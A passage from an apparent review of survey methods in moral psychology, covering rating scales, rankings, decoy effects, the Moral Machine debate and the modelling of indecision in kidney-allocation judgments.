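Some of the fall in diverting is unsurprising, since people willing to do either could now choose only one. But the separate answers imply that at least 34.5% of people (75.5 minus 41) would divert the boxcar but refuse to drop the man. If their views stayed the same, they would also divert it in the combined version, yet only 18.1% of people did. The combined version therefore seems to have changed some people's judgments, not just their use of a scale.

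Barak-Corren and colleagues think that people who see both situations look for a principle they can state. "Save the most lives" supports dropping the man, and "never actively harm anyone" supports doing neither. Diverting the boxcar but refusing to drop the man requires a subtler principle, that one may cause a death as a side effect but not as a means. Few people can put that into words. Joint evaluation may therefore favour principles that are easy to state over ones that people follow but can't explain.

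People rate cases more consistently when they see them together. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable*, 1,313 people rated five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent, and gave different ratings to the two cases in 62% of the pairs. Everyone then rated the cases again. The total difference within pairs shrank by 23% among people who saw the cases on separate screens and by 38% among those who saw each pair together. It shrank by 48% in another group, who were asked to check their own consistency, but the extra improvement was not statistically significant. A quarter of the inconsistent pairs stayed exactly the same even when people saw the cases together, which may mean that some respondents didn't regard them as equivalent.

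### Order, wording and the number of points

Even when two acts are shown together, the order in which people judge them can affect the ratings. Geiser, Silver and Small (2022), in *Reluctance to Downplay Harm*, asked 1,168 people to rate from 0 to 10 how severely to punish the sexual misconduct of the comedian Louis CK and the more serious misconduct of the film producer Harvey Weinstein. People who judged Louis CK first gave him 4.9 and Weinstein 7.8, a gap of 2.9 points. When people judged Weinstein first, the gap was 2.1 points, and 17% gave both men the same punishment, compared with 6% when Louis CK came first.

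The question's direction had a similar effect. People were more likely to answer "equal" when asked which of two offences deserved less punishment than when asked which deserved more. In one pair, one drunk driver had killed three people and the other had killed one. The later article, *Reluctance to Downplay*, reports seven experiments with 6,075 Americans and attributes the pattern to a fear of seeming to excuse the lesser wrong. The effect was larger for judgments that reflected on the respondent's moral character. Equal ratings are therefore weaker evidence of indifference than they seem, at least for wrongdoing. Researchers can't assume the same of the kidney rules, because calling one fair rule less fair than another wouldn't seem to excuse a wrong.

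By comparison, the choice between moral words has little effect on ratings. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, had 740 people respond to 15 stories on a 9-point scale. Average disapproval was 5.81 when people judged whether the acts were "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". Adding "morally" lowered average disapproval from 5.76 to 5.57, mainly because people disapproved less of disgusting acts.

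The order of the stories had a much larger effect in one part of the same experiment. Three stories involved killing one person to save others from a trolley. Average disapproval of these acts was 3.73 when people began with the story about diverting the trolley with a switch and 4.90 when they began with the one about pushing a man off a footbridge. This 1.17-point difference is more than three times the largest difference between the four words. Randomising the order of cases in a survey keeps any one order from biasing the average, but the order can still affect each person's ratings.

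The number of points on a scale can change what a question implies. Some studies show two options at opposite ends of a scale and ask whether the difference between them matters morally. A seven-point scale has a midpoint for people who think it doesn't matter, but a six-point scale forces everyone to lean one way, which suggests that it should matter. *Scale Effects in Moral Relevance Assessment* (2017) found that switching between odd and even numbers of points could change people's judgments qualitatively. The experiments ruled out several explanations based on simple measurement distortion.

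### Why honest ratings can produce a misleading average

Even if everyone used a scale in the same way, an average would depend on the numbers that researchers give to its categories. Researchers who number the categories 1 to 5 assume that the step from "very unfair" to "unfair" is as large as the step from "fair" to "very fair", although respondents never said the steps were equal.

In this invented example, 100 people rate two rules for allocating kidneys. The new numbers keep the categories in the same order but make the gap between the first two categories three times as large as each of the other gaps.

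| Category | Usual number | New number | Youngest first | Sickest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unfair | 1 | 1 | 30 people | 5 people |
| Unfair | 2 | 4 | 10 people | 20 people |
| Neither | 3 | 5 | 5 people | 50 people |
| Fair | 4 | 6 | 15 people | 20 people |
| Very fair | 5 | 7 | 40 people | 5 people |
| **Mean, usual numbers** | | | **3.25** | **3.00** |
| **Mean, new numbers** | | | **4.65** | **4.90** |

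Replacing the usual numbers with the new ones changes the winner from "youngest first" to "sickest first", though nobody has changed an answer. The new numbers are reasonable if people who call a rule "very unfair" object to it much more strongly than those who call it "unfair".

A formula shows when this can happen. Let n(k) be the number given to category k, and let F(k) be the share of people who put a rule in category k or lower. For youngest first (Y) and sickest first (S):

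mean(Y) − mean(S) = the sum, for k = 1 to 4, of [n(k+1) − n(k)] × [F_S(k) − F_Y(k)]

The first bracket is the size of a step, which is always positive if the categories stay in order. The second bracket is −0.25, −0.15, +0.30 and +0.35 for the four steps. With equal steps, the sum is +0.25. Tripling the first step changes the sum to −0.25.

No relabelling can reverse the order if the second bracket never changes sign. This happens when one rule has at least as large a share of people above every dividing line between categories, and a larger share above at least one. Statisticians call this *first-order stochastic dominance*. Suppose "longest wait" received 2, 10, 40, 30 and 18 ratings, from "very unfair" to "very fair". The shares at or below the first four categories would be 2%, 12%, 52% and 82%, compared with 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% for "sickest first". "Longest wait" would then have the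 higher mean whatever increasing numbers the researcher chose.

Economists have argued about this problem mostly over happiness surveys. In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) contend that ranking two groups by average happiness requires conditions so strong that real data are unlikely ever to meet them. They treat answers such as "very happy" and "pretty happy" as intervals on a continuous scale. The difference in average happiness between groups is then usually not *identified*, meaning that even unlimited survey data couldn't settle it without further assumptions.

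They argue that the estimated distributions for two groups almost always cross. Two normal distributions with different spreads always do, even if they cross far out among extremely happy or unhappy people. Stretching that part of the scale enough reverses the averages. In an earlier version of the paper, Bond and Lang showed that whether men appeared to have become happier relative to women depended on the choice of a normal or a log-normal distribution for happiness. Threshold models, which estimate where people move from one category to the next, have the same problem because they also have to assume a distribution.

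Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, reply that a reversal may be possible but not plausible. In their experiments, people's use of wellbeing scales departed only mildly from equal steps. They then re-estimated more than 30,000 results from over 80 economics papers. Relabelling could reverse the direction of about 60% of the results if it only had to keep the categories in order, but only about 20% if the steps also had to stay within the range their experiments made plausible. Results with very strong statistical support were the least likely to be reversible.

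The reply is much less reassuring about the size of effects. Within the same plausible range, estimates of how much income would make up for unemployment could vary tenfold. Kaiser and Lepinteur found similar risks of reversal in studies of trust, risk aversion and political preferences. Moral ratings may behave the same way. If so, a large difference in means would usually show which of two rules people approve of more, but would be a poor guide to how much more.

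Another reply is to compare medians, because renumbering the categories in the same order does not change which rule has the higher median. In the invented survey, the median answer is "fair" for youngest first and "neither" for sickest first. But the median does not reflect how strongly the 30 people who called youngest first "very unfair" object to it. A hospital worried about imposing a rule that many people find intolerable would need to look directly at the share of people who called it "very unfair".

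Dominance doesn't fully solve the problem either. Kaiser and Lepinteur acknowledge that people who choose the same category can differ, so inferring their underlying views requires assuming that these hidden differences don't outweigh the visible ones. They also assume that everyone uses the scale in the same way, which fails when one group thinks of pranks and another thinks of atrocities. The prank's ratings could then lie above the war crime's at every category, and no relabelling would put the two acts in the right order.

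## Does asking for a full ranking give the same result as rating or comparing?

Ranking avoids the problem of people using a rating scale differently, because nobody has to decide what counts as "very unfair". On average, rankings and ratings usually put options in much the same order, but they can give very different results about which views the same people tend to hold.

Most of the evidence comes from research on values, which are general principles such as honesty or obedience that people use to judge conduct. The psychologist Milton Rokeach had people rank two lists of 18 values. He and other supporters of ranking argued that it makes people distinguish between values they regard as similar. Other researchers preferred ratings, partly because ranking takes, by one estimate, about three times as long.

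### Thirteen qualities in a child

*The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) compared the formats using an experiment in the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. An earlier write-up, *The Measurement of Values for Children*, gives the details. In 1980, the survey asked parents about 13 qualities that a child might have and assigned the format at random.

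In one format, 655 parents picked the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of all. These choices give a partial ranking, with five tiers of 1, 2, 7, 2 and 1 qualities. In the other format, 318 parents rated each quality on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

The average order of the qualities was nearly identical under the two methods, with a rank correlation of 0.966. In both, the first quality was honesty and the last was acting as a boy or girl should. The methods differed much more in the share of parents who placed each quality high.

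| Quality | Ranked in the top three | Rated "extremely important" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| Has good sense and sound judgment | 41.1% | 40.3% |
| Obeys parents | 31.6% | 44.7% |
| Has self-control | 13.7% | 35.5% |
| Neat and clean | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Acts as a boy or girl should | 3.4% | 24.8% |

Respondents who ranked the qualities could choose only three, while those who rated them called 4.4 "extremely important" on average. A quarter of the raters gave neatness the highest score, but someone who saw only the rankings might conclude that hardly any parents care much about it.

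The ratings and rankings also differed in how the qualities were related. In the ratings, all 13 were positively correlated. Parents who gave high scores to qualities that reflect independence, such as curiosity and good judgment, also tended to give high scores to those that reflect conformity, such as obedience and good manners, and the two underlying factors had a correlation of 0.68. In the rankings, independence and conformity were opposite ends of a single dimension. A researcher using ratings could therefore report that parents who value obedience also value independence, while one using rankings could report that they value it less.

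### Why ratings rise together and rankings pull apart

Each format can produce its own pattern even when people's views of the options are unrelated. Suppose that a person's rating of a kidney rule is g + e, where g is how generous she is with scores in general and e is her view of that particular rule. If her views of different rules are unrelated, the correlation between the ratings of any two rules is

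Var(g) / [Var(g) + Var(e)]

Some people give high scores to everything and others give low ones. If this generosity varies as much between people as their views of a rule do, it alone produces a correlation of 0.5.

Rankings have the opposite problem. A person who puts one rule first has only lower places left for the others. Suppose people rank n rules at random, so that every rank has the same variance V and every pair of rules has the same correlation ρ. The ranks always add up to the same total (6 for three rules), so the variance of their sum is zero:

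nV + n(n − 1)ρV = 0, which gives ρ = −1/(n − 1)

The same people, with the same unrelated views on three rules, would produce a correlation of +0.5 by rating the rules and −0.5 by ranking them.

Ranking 13 qualities at random produces an average correlation of only −0.08 between any two of them, but the qualities in the parents' survey came in clusters, which can make the negative correlation much stronger. If everyone ranked all the conformity qualities as one block and all the independence qualities as another, the correlation between the blocks would be −1, as it is for any list of two. The rankings are therefore weak evidence that parents see obedience and independence as opposed, since many may want both and only slightly prefer one.

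Researchers often try to correct ratings by subtracting each person's average score. This removes differences in how generously people score, but it introduces the distortion found in rankings. In the example with three rules, the correlation would change from +0.5 to −0.5. The correction also erases real disapproval, since Ben's scores of 1, 3 and 2 would become identical to those of someone who gave the same rules 5, 7 and 6.

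Two tests of whether rankings or ratings work better gave different answers. In the 1980 study, education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44% of the variation in how parents weighed independence against conformity when the researchers measured it with rankings, and 27% when they used ratings. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, tested how well each format predicted people's moral and political judgments. The same participants ranked and rated 42 values, gave their attitudes to 30 controversial issues and judged whether 74 behaviours were ethically acceptable. The team examined 36 links between values and judgments, half of them between honesty and the acceptability of particular dishonest acts.

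Ratings predicted these judgments better overall, and they also tended to do so among participants who gave many values the same score, the people whom ranking is supposed to help. If these participants had given tied scores only out of laziness, making them choose an order should have improved the predictions. It seems more likely that many of the ties were sincere and that ranking added distinctions these people didn't really make.

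The two results are compatible. Rankings suit questions about which of two values takes priority, as in the parents' survey. But how wrong someone finds a lie presumably depends on how much she values honesty, whether or not she values courage more. Maio's test is therefore more relevant for predicting judgments of particular acts.

### Picking the best and worst many times

A single best-and-worst pick leaves most of a long list unordered. *Best-worst scaling* deals with this by repeating the pick over many small sets drawn from the list. A simple score for each item is

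(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

A kidney rule that appears six times and is picked as best four times and worst once scores 0.5. If respondents instead keep picking the next best and next worst from one set, they eventually produce a full ranking.

In *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, Lee, Soutar and Louviere compared two ways of measuring values among Australian adults. They randomly assigned 202 people to rate values and 404 to pick the most and least important from each of 11 small sets. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten types of value, which includes benevolence, security and power.

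Both groups put benevolence first and power last. Four of the ten values had the same average rating, 4.36, but best-worst scores separated most of these. The best-worst scores also fitted Schwartz's theory better. That theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The rank correlation between the predicted and observed order around the circle was 0.99 for best-worst scores and 0.73 for ratings.

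The comparison somewhat unfairly favours best-worst scaling. The rating survey had 57 items, while the best-worst task used 30 that had proved reliable in earlier studies. The shorter list probably also explains much of the 12 minutes that the best-worst version saved. Each person's best-worst scores also add up to zero, so they have the same built-in negative correlations as rankings, which may make it easier to find the conflicts that Schwartz predicted.

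Much of the advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted the ratings for each person's average. Raw ratings produced 86 correlations between a value and everyday behaviours that should have reflected a different value, compared with 28 for best-worst scores and 20 for adjusted ratings. Best-worst scaling is therefore a good way to get a ranking from people who would otherwise rate everything highly, though like other rankings it doesn't show whether they approve of the items.

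Health researchers also use *profile-case* best-worst scaling, in which the respondent sees a single programme and picks its best and worst features. For *Australian public preferences for the funding of new health technologies* (2014), 930 adults did this and also made ordinary choices between technologies. In both tasks they favoured prevention, early diagnosis, and technologies that helped younger people or larger numbers of people. But the features' order of importance differed between the tasks, and the two sets of weights correlated poorly.

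*A systematic review comparing the acceptability, validity and concordance* (Whitty and Oliveira Gonçalves, 2017) found that such disagreements were common across health studies. One reason may be that a respondent who names the best feature of a programme never has to give up one programme to get another. Only one study in the review compared ordinary choices with best-worst picks among whole options, and it suggested that the two may agree. A hospital that wants to know which patient or rule people would choose should therefore have them pick among patients or rules, not among their features.

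### Oregon's list of treatments

Researchers can also build a ranking from ratings without asking anyone to rank. Oregon did this around 1990 to decide which treatments to cover under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. According to *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, telephone interviewers had 1,001 residents rate symptoms and disabilities from 0, "as bad as death", to 100, "good health". A state commission used such ratings to estimate the benefit of each treatment and then ranked 709 pairs of conditions and treatments by cost-effectiveness.

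The list ranked surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, both of which can be fatal, at about the same level as dental caps (Baron and Ubel, 2001, *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*). The commission found this unacceptable and stopped ordering the list by cost-effectiveness alone.

Some experts blamed technical flaws and measurement error. Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (1996), in *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices*, tested whether people would reject priorities based on their own ratings even if the calculations were perfect. Economics students first valued several health conditions, either by rating them on a scale, by saying what risk of death they would accept for better health, or by saying how much life they would give up for it. They then chose between groups of patients that their own answers had made equally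 good options, as in the studies of matched programmes.

One condition was a small cyst on the hand that hurt about once a month. Its average rating was 92 on a scale from 0 (death) to 100 (perfect health). Taken literally, these ratings imply that curing 12.5 cysts does as much good as saving one life (100 ÷ 8 = 12.5).

The students firmly rejected such exchanges. Their choices implied that treating severely ill people was between 10 and 100,000 times as valuable as their earlier answers had implied. Similar conflicts appeared with all three methods of valuing health, so the rating scale was not the only problem.

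Part of the conflict comes from how people use the scale. In an experiment in *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility* (Baron, Wu and colleagues, 2001), 19 of 20 people said that it was worse for a blind person to become deaf than for a healthy person to become blind. On a scale from no impairment to blind and deaf, blindness should therefore have been less than halfway along, but 19 of the 20 put it at least halfway. People seem to exaggerate the harm of milder conditions on such scales, which would push treatments for minor problems too high on a list like Oregon's.

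The questions are also about different things. A person can think that a disability is halfway between death and good health for the patient and still believe that saving 25 lives should take priority over curing 100 people of it, perhaps because she wants to rescue people in mortal danger first, whatever the total benefit. No improvement to the rating scale would capture that view, because people doing the rating task are never asked who should be treated first.

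But the students' choices weren't a reliable standard either. Some implied that one treatment was ten times as beneficial as another, while others implied it was a hundred times as beneficial. The experiment shows that ratings of health states are a poor substitute for asking about priorities, but it doesn't supply a better list.

Baron and Ubel came closer to testing a ranking directly by showing people priority lists based on their own ratings. In the first experiment, 70 people rated 16 treatments with the costs in view, and 47 then wanted to move at least one treatment. They tended to move expensive and highly beneficial treatments up, although the average correlation with cost was weak, at 0.11. It was about 0.4 in an experiment where people rated only the benefits and the researchers divided by cost to make the list. Baron and Ubel think people neglect cost when looking at a finished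 list, and they advise repeating the ratings more carefully instead of adjusting the order by intuition. That advice is reasonable if people have overlooked the cost, but not if they think a life-saving treatment should come first even when it is expensive.

### Does a third option change the order of the other two?

A ranking of three rules implies an answer for every pair, but a person might answer differently if she saw the pair alone. Treating rankings and pairwise comparisons as equivalent assumes that how she orders two rules doesn't depend on what else is on the list. Economists call this *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and the Plackett-Luce model, a standard way to estimate scores from rankings, makes the same assumption.

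Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, tested the assumption by adding a *decoy*, an option clearly worse than one of the others. In one example, a hurricane has hit a town and the respondent must choose one of three rescue plans.

| Plan | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% chance of saving 25 people | 40% chance of saving 25 people |
| B | 30% chance of saving 33 people | 30% chance of saving 33 people |
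| Decoy | 40% chance of saving 22 people | 25% chance of saving 33 people |

The decoy is plainly worse than A in the first version and plainly worse than B in the second. Nobody has a good reason to pick it, so it shouldn't affect the choice between A and B. But in many other kinds of decision, people favour whichever option is plainly better than the decoy, which psychologists call the *attraction effect*.

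The effect also appeared among the 51 students who chose between rescue plans, each of whom answered ten pairs of questions like this one. Most of the time they chose the same plan in both versions. When they switched between A and B, the switch usually followed the decoy, meaning that they chose A when the decoy resembled a worse A and B when it resembled a worse B. This was true of 84% of switches when the decoy was worse on one attribute and 76% when it was worse on both, compared with 33% in a control condition where the decoy was worse than both plans. Switches that followed the decoy occurred in only about 10% to 20% of the pairs.

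Hao and Lewis then used scenarios with fewer numbers, such as deciding which prisoner to release based on the motive for a robbery and the age of the victim. Decoys still caused reversals, but the size of the effect varied. One reason is that people disagree about which motives are worse, so some did not see the intended decoy as inferior. Moral surveys may therefore be less vulnerable to decoys when their options differ in ways that people rank differently.

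People chose one of three options in every question in these experiments, so the results don't show how they would have chosen between A and B alone, or whether a full ranking would change in the same way. But someone who ranks a list by picking the best option first, then the best of the rest, is making the same kind of choice. Suppose a hospital added a fourth kidney rule, D, "sickest first, but relatives of hospital staff can jump the queue". Almost everyone would consider D worse than plain "sickest first" (B), and adding it might make B look better compared with "youngest first" (A).

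Adding D can also change the result even if nobody changes their mind about A and B. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A. With only A and B to rank, A has an average rank of 1.4 and B has 1.6, so A wins. Now add D. The 60 rank the rules A, B, D, and the 40, who object strongly to using age, rank them B, D, A. A's average rank is now 1.8 and B's is still 1.6, so B wins.

- **A:** (60 × 1 + 40 × 3) / 100 = 1.8
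- **B:** (60 × 2 + 40 × 1) / 100 = 1.6
- **D:** (60 × 3 + 40 × 2) / 100 = 2.6

B now wins, although 60 people still prefer A to B and nobody prefers D to B. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting how many people put A above B instead of averaging the ranks. Counting pairs can't undo an attraction effect, because respondents have changed how they order A and B. To detect one, researchers would have to give some respondents only A and B, give others A and B with different added rules, and check whether the share who prefer A stays the same.

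## What changes when people may say that neither option is better?

An apparently strong moral preference can almost vanish when people get an extra answer such as "treat both equally" or "flip a coin". The clearest case is gender. In one experiment on driverless cars, 87.7% of people chose to save women over men when they had to pick, but when another group could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. For preferences based on age, the size of the change depends on how researchers word the extra answer.

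### How the Moral Machine turns choices into averages

The Moral Machine website showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course or swerve, and either would kill someone. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, but could not answer that both were equally bad. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories for *The Moral Machine Experiment*.

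The two outcomes could differ on up to nine features: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, high or low social status, crossing legally or jaywalking, passengers or pedestrians, and staying on course or swerving. These features combine into millions of possible crashes, so the team used *conjoint analysis*, which estimates the average effect of each feature from choices in which several features vary at once. Here is an invented example with two features.

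| Crash | Spare the young | Spare the old |
|---|---|---|
| Young people cross legally, old people jaywalk | 90% | 10% |
| Young people jaywalk, old people cross legally | 60% | 40% |

If both crashes are equally common, people spare the young 75% of the time and the old 25%, so the effect of being young is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. They spare those who cross legally in 90% of the first crashes and 40% of the second, or 65% on average, so the effect of crossing legally is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. The young cross legally as often as the old, so the effect of crossing legally cancels out of the effect of age.

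In the real data, the probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old. Visitors had to spare one side, so they spared the young in about 74.5% of crashes between young and old. Being human and being in the larger group also had large effects. Visitors also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly.

### Adding "treat them equally"

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that these choices can't show whether people want cars to ignore features such as gender. They recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, roughly matching each country's population in age, gender and ethnicity, and kept the 2,352 who passed their attention checks. Participants answered eight questions about how to program cars, one for each Moral Machine feature except species.

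In one study, 1,129 randomly selected participants had to choose whether a self-driving car should, for example, kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other 1,223 could also answer that the car should treat both groups' lives equally. Equal treatment was their most common answer to every question except the one about saving more lives.

On gender, at most 2.1% of the second group wanted cars to save women over men. The two groups should have held similar views, so nearly all of the 87.7% who saved women in the first group were probably breaking a tie. Erlandsson's American participants also broke a tie when they judged 100 women equivalent to 100 men and then chose the women.

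A forced choice about one feature may even exaggerate such tie-breaking. The 87.7% to 12.3% split on gender is an effect of 0.75 on the Moral Machine's scale, which is larger than the website's effect for age. On the website, however, gender was among the weakest features. One likely reason for the difference is that the website's crashes also varied in other ways, such as whether the car had to swerve, so visitors could base their choice on something else.

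A second study checked whether people liked "treat equally" only because it didn't mention killing. Its new third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Among 843 Americans, 92.6% chose it for gender, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for social status. The exception was breaking the law, where 53.1% wanted the car to spare law-abiding people over law-breakers.

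In a third study, 993 Americans had to choose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives and whether the car had to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features, such as age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes. Because people had to choose between whole packages of features, this result is hard to interpret for any single feature. Someone who wants cars to spare children but finds discrimination by status repugnant would also have picked the first car.

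Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine a Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The total choices might reveal a racial bias, but they wouldn't show that people want cars to discriminate by race.

### The Moral Machine team's reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues concede that visitors couldn't state a preference for equality, but point out that a visitor who thinks age shouldn't count could still act on that view by deciding every crash by its other features. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have been close to zero.

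That is a good reason not to dismiss the effect of 0.49 altogether. But it holds only if visitors apply the principle in all 13 crashes of a session, and someone who values the lives equally may still spare a child out of slightly greater sympathy.

The team's objection to the wording is stronger. In Bigman and Gray's first study, two of the answers stated whom the car would kill, while the third, "treat equally", mentioned no deaths. It could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

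Support for equality fell when the second study mentioned killing. The manuscript of the reply gives the drop as 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, whereas the published version has "by 16 percentage points to 27%". The manuscript is almost certainly right, because *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) reports a 16-point fall for age, from 77.3% in the first study to 61.1% in the second, which is far above 27%. Some of the fall may come from the change of sample, since the second study had no British participants.

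Awad and colleagues also reported data from sliders, one for each feature, that visitors could set after judging 13 crashes. The unlabelled midpoint meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 visitors, the most common setting was equality for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, all of which had only weakly affected choices in the crashes. For species, number of lives, age and legal crossing, the settings leaned the same way as the choices. Settings and choices clearly differed only for social status, where visitors had favoured high-status people in the crashes but set the slider to equality.

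However, the website started each slider at an estimate of the visitor's preference, calculated from that visitor's forced choices, rather than at the midpoint. Anyone who left a slider alone therefore counted as confirming those choices. More than 99% of visitors moved at least one slider, but only about a third (190,862) moved the one that people adjusted least often.

The pattern was the same when the team counted only sliders that visitors had moved. This makes the agreement more credible, but visitors dragging a slider towards the middle may stop too early, just as people may stay too close to a printed number in a matching task. The gap for social status is the most convincing slider result, because visitors had to move the slider away from its starting point to produce it.

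Both sides' data therefore suggest that most people don't want cars to consider gender or status. They still disagree about age.

### What would an impartial car do?

Part of the disagreement may come from the word "equally", which doesn't specify what the car should do. Several rules ignore personal features but lead to different outcomes. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man. If it always stays on course, it kills the woman just because she was in the way. If it chooses at random, each of them has a 50% chance of surviving. When three people are on one side and one is on the other, a random choice gives the group no better chance than the individual, while a rule of saving the most lives always spares the three.

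Paulo and colleagues distinguish *impartiality*, which only forbids considering certain features, from the rule a car also needs to make a decision. They asked 102 people about three pairs of victims: a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Besides choosing between the two victims, participants could always choose a specific rule, which was either inaction, random choice or alternating between the two. When each rule was available, participants chose inaction 76% of the time, random choice 67% and alternation 61%.

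The table compares their results with Bigman and Gray's. The last row averages the three rules.

| Third answer | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups' lives equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide who lives and dies without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a specific impartial rule | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Support for ignoring age falls from a large majority to a minority as the answer becomes more explicit about what the car will do, while support for ignoring gender hardly changes. The last study was small, but a drop of 20 points is too large to put down to chance. Some people who say they want equal treatment for young and old may not have pictured the car killing a child, while others may accept the principle but dislike the particular rule on offer. Researchers need to ask about both before they can report that the public wants cars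 to ignore age.

### Indifference and conflict

People can also decline to choose because they can't decide. Flanigan and Si illustrate the two main reasons, indifference and conflict. If a runaway trolley must hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, most people would be indifferent, because nothing important favours either. If it must hit either the chooser's mother or 1,000 strangers, the chooser has powerful reasons on both sides and may feel torn.

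Their model keeps separate totals for the two sides. Let s₁ be the combined strength of a person's reasons for patient 1, and s₂ that of her reasons for patient 2. Her state depends on two thresholds, a and b:

- **Indifference:** s₁ + s₂ is less than a.
- **Conflict:** s₁ + s₂ is at least a, but the gap between s₁ and s₂ is less than b × (s₁ + s₂).
- **Clear preference:** s₁ + s₂ is at least a, and the gap is at least b × (s₁ + s₂).

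With both thresholds at 0.25, three invented pairs of kidney patients come out like this.

| Patient 1 compared with patient 2 | s₁ | s₂ | Sum | Gap | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has waited one week longer | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Indifference |
| Is much sicker but has waited far less | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| Is much sicker but slightly older | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Clear preference |

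The gap is the same in the first two pairs, so a model that uses only the gap treats them the same way. But a hospital could reasonably use the extra week to decide the first, while many people would find the second agonising.

People seem to experience such conflict. Flanigan and Si searched 20 interviews about kidney decisions, conducted by Keswani's team, for hesitation, hedging, changes of mind and discomfort, and found at least one of these signs in 18. One participant, comparing a parent who would gain 10 years with a childless patient who would gain 20, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The 18 probably include some people who merely speak cautiously, since hedging alone was enough to be counted.

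Removing the middle answers may also affect a judgment while it is still forming. In *Paradigm constraints on moral decision-making dynamics* (Gautheron, Quinton and colleagues, 2023), people used a computer mouse to respond to moral statements. Some could only choose between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", while others could click anywhere between the two. The mouse paths differed from an early stage, and the team ruled out the possibility that this was only because people were planning different hand movements.

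### Flipping a coin for a kidney

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens to undecided answers when people have to choose. Participants saw 15 pairs of kidney patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependent children. One group of 62 could give the kidney to either patient or flip a coin, and another group of 60 had to pick a patient. In the table, the "favoured" patient is the one who got more votes. Both groups favoured the same patient in every pair.

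| | Coin allowed: favoured | Coin allowed: other | Coin allowed: coin | Forced: favoured | Forced: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 pairs | 581 | 74 | 275 | 751 | 149 |
| Pair 1 | 31 | 5 | 26 | 38 | 22 |
| Pair 10 | 22 | 5 | 35 | 54 | 6 |

People flipped the coin in 30% of their answers. Researchers often handle undecided answers by discarding them or by giving each patient half a vote. Discarding them gives the favoured patients 88.7% of the votes, and splitting them gives 77.3%. The forced group gave the same patients 83.4%, so neither method reproduces what people do when they must choose. McElfresh and colleagues found both differences statistically significant, but their test treated each person's 15 answers as if they came from 15 different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

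If the two groups held similar views, about 71% of the coin-flip answers would have gone to the favoured patient under forced choice. The share varied widely between pairs, from nearly all of the 35 people who flipped the coin in pair 10 to only about 8 of the 26 in pair 1. These are rough estimates from small groups, but they suggest that people who choose the coin flip may mostly lean towards the favoured patient in one pair but not in another.

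Letting people choose a coin flip never changed which patient they favored, but it did change how decisive small differences looked. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. A system that learned from the forced answers would give the kidney to the lighter drinker every time.

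"Flip a coin" is an imperfect measure of indecision, because some people who choose it may firmly believe that a lottery is the fairest way to allocate a kidney. A survey could distinguish them from people who are undecided by offering "use a lottery" and "I can't decide" as separate answers.

### Five explanations for not choosing

McElfresh and colleagues turned several theories of indecision into mathematical models. Each model assigns every patient a latent utility and uses a threshold to determine when a person would rather not choose.

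| Model | The person doesn't choose when | Possible thought |
|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | the two utilities are close | "They're much the same." |
| Max-δ | the two utilities are far apart | No obvious one |
| Min-U | both utilities are low | "Neither is a good candidate." |
| Max-U | both utilities are high | "Both deserve it too much." |
| Dom | neither patient is clearly better on every feature | "Each has something the other lacks." |

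They included Max-δ for completeness, since it seems odd to be undecided when one patient is a much better choice. Flanigan and Si consider their idea of indifference close to Min-U and their idea of conflict a mixture of Max-U and Min-δ.

To compare the models, the team gave 132 people 40 random pairs each, with the coin available, and excluded the 26 people who never used it. For each of the remaining 106, they fitted the models to 20 answers and tested them on the other 20. Min-δ fitted best for 29 people, Max-U for 22, Max-δ for 11, Min-U for 8 and Dom for nobody. A small neural network fitted best for 30 people, but for the typical person it predicted new answers worse than random guessing. For the other six, the best fit was either a standard choice model or a random one.

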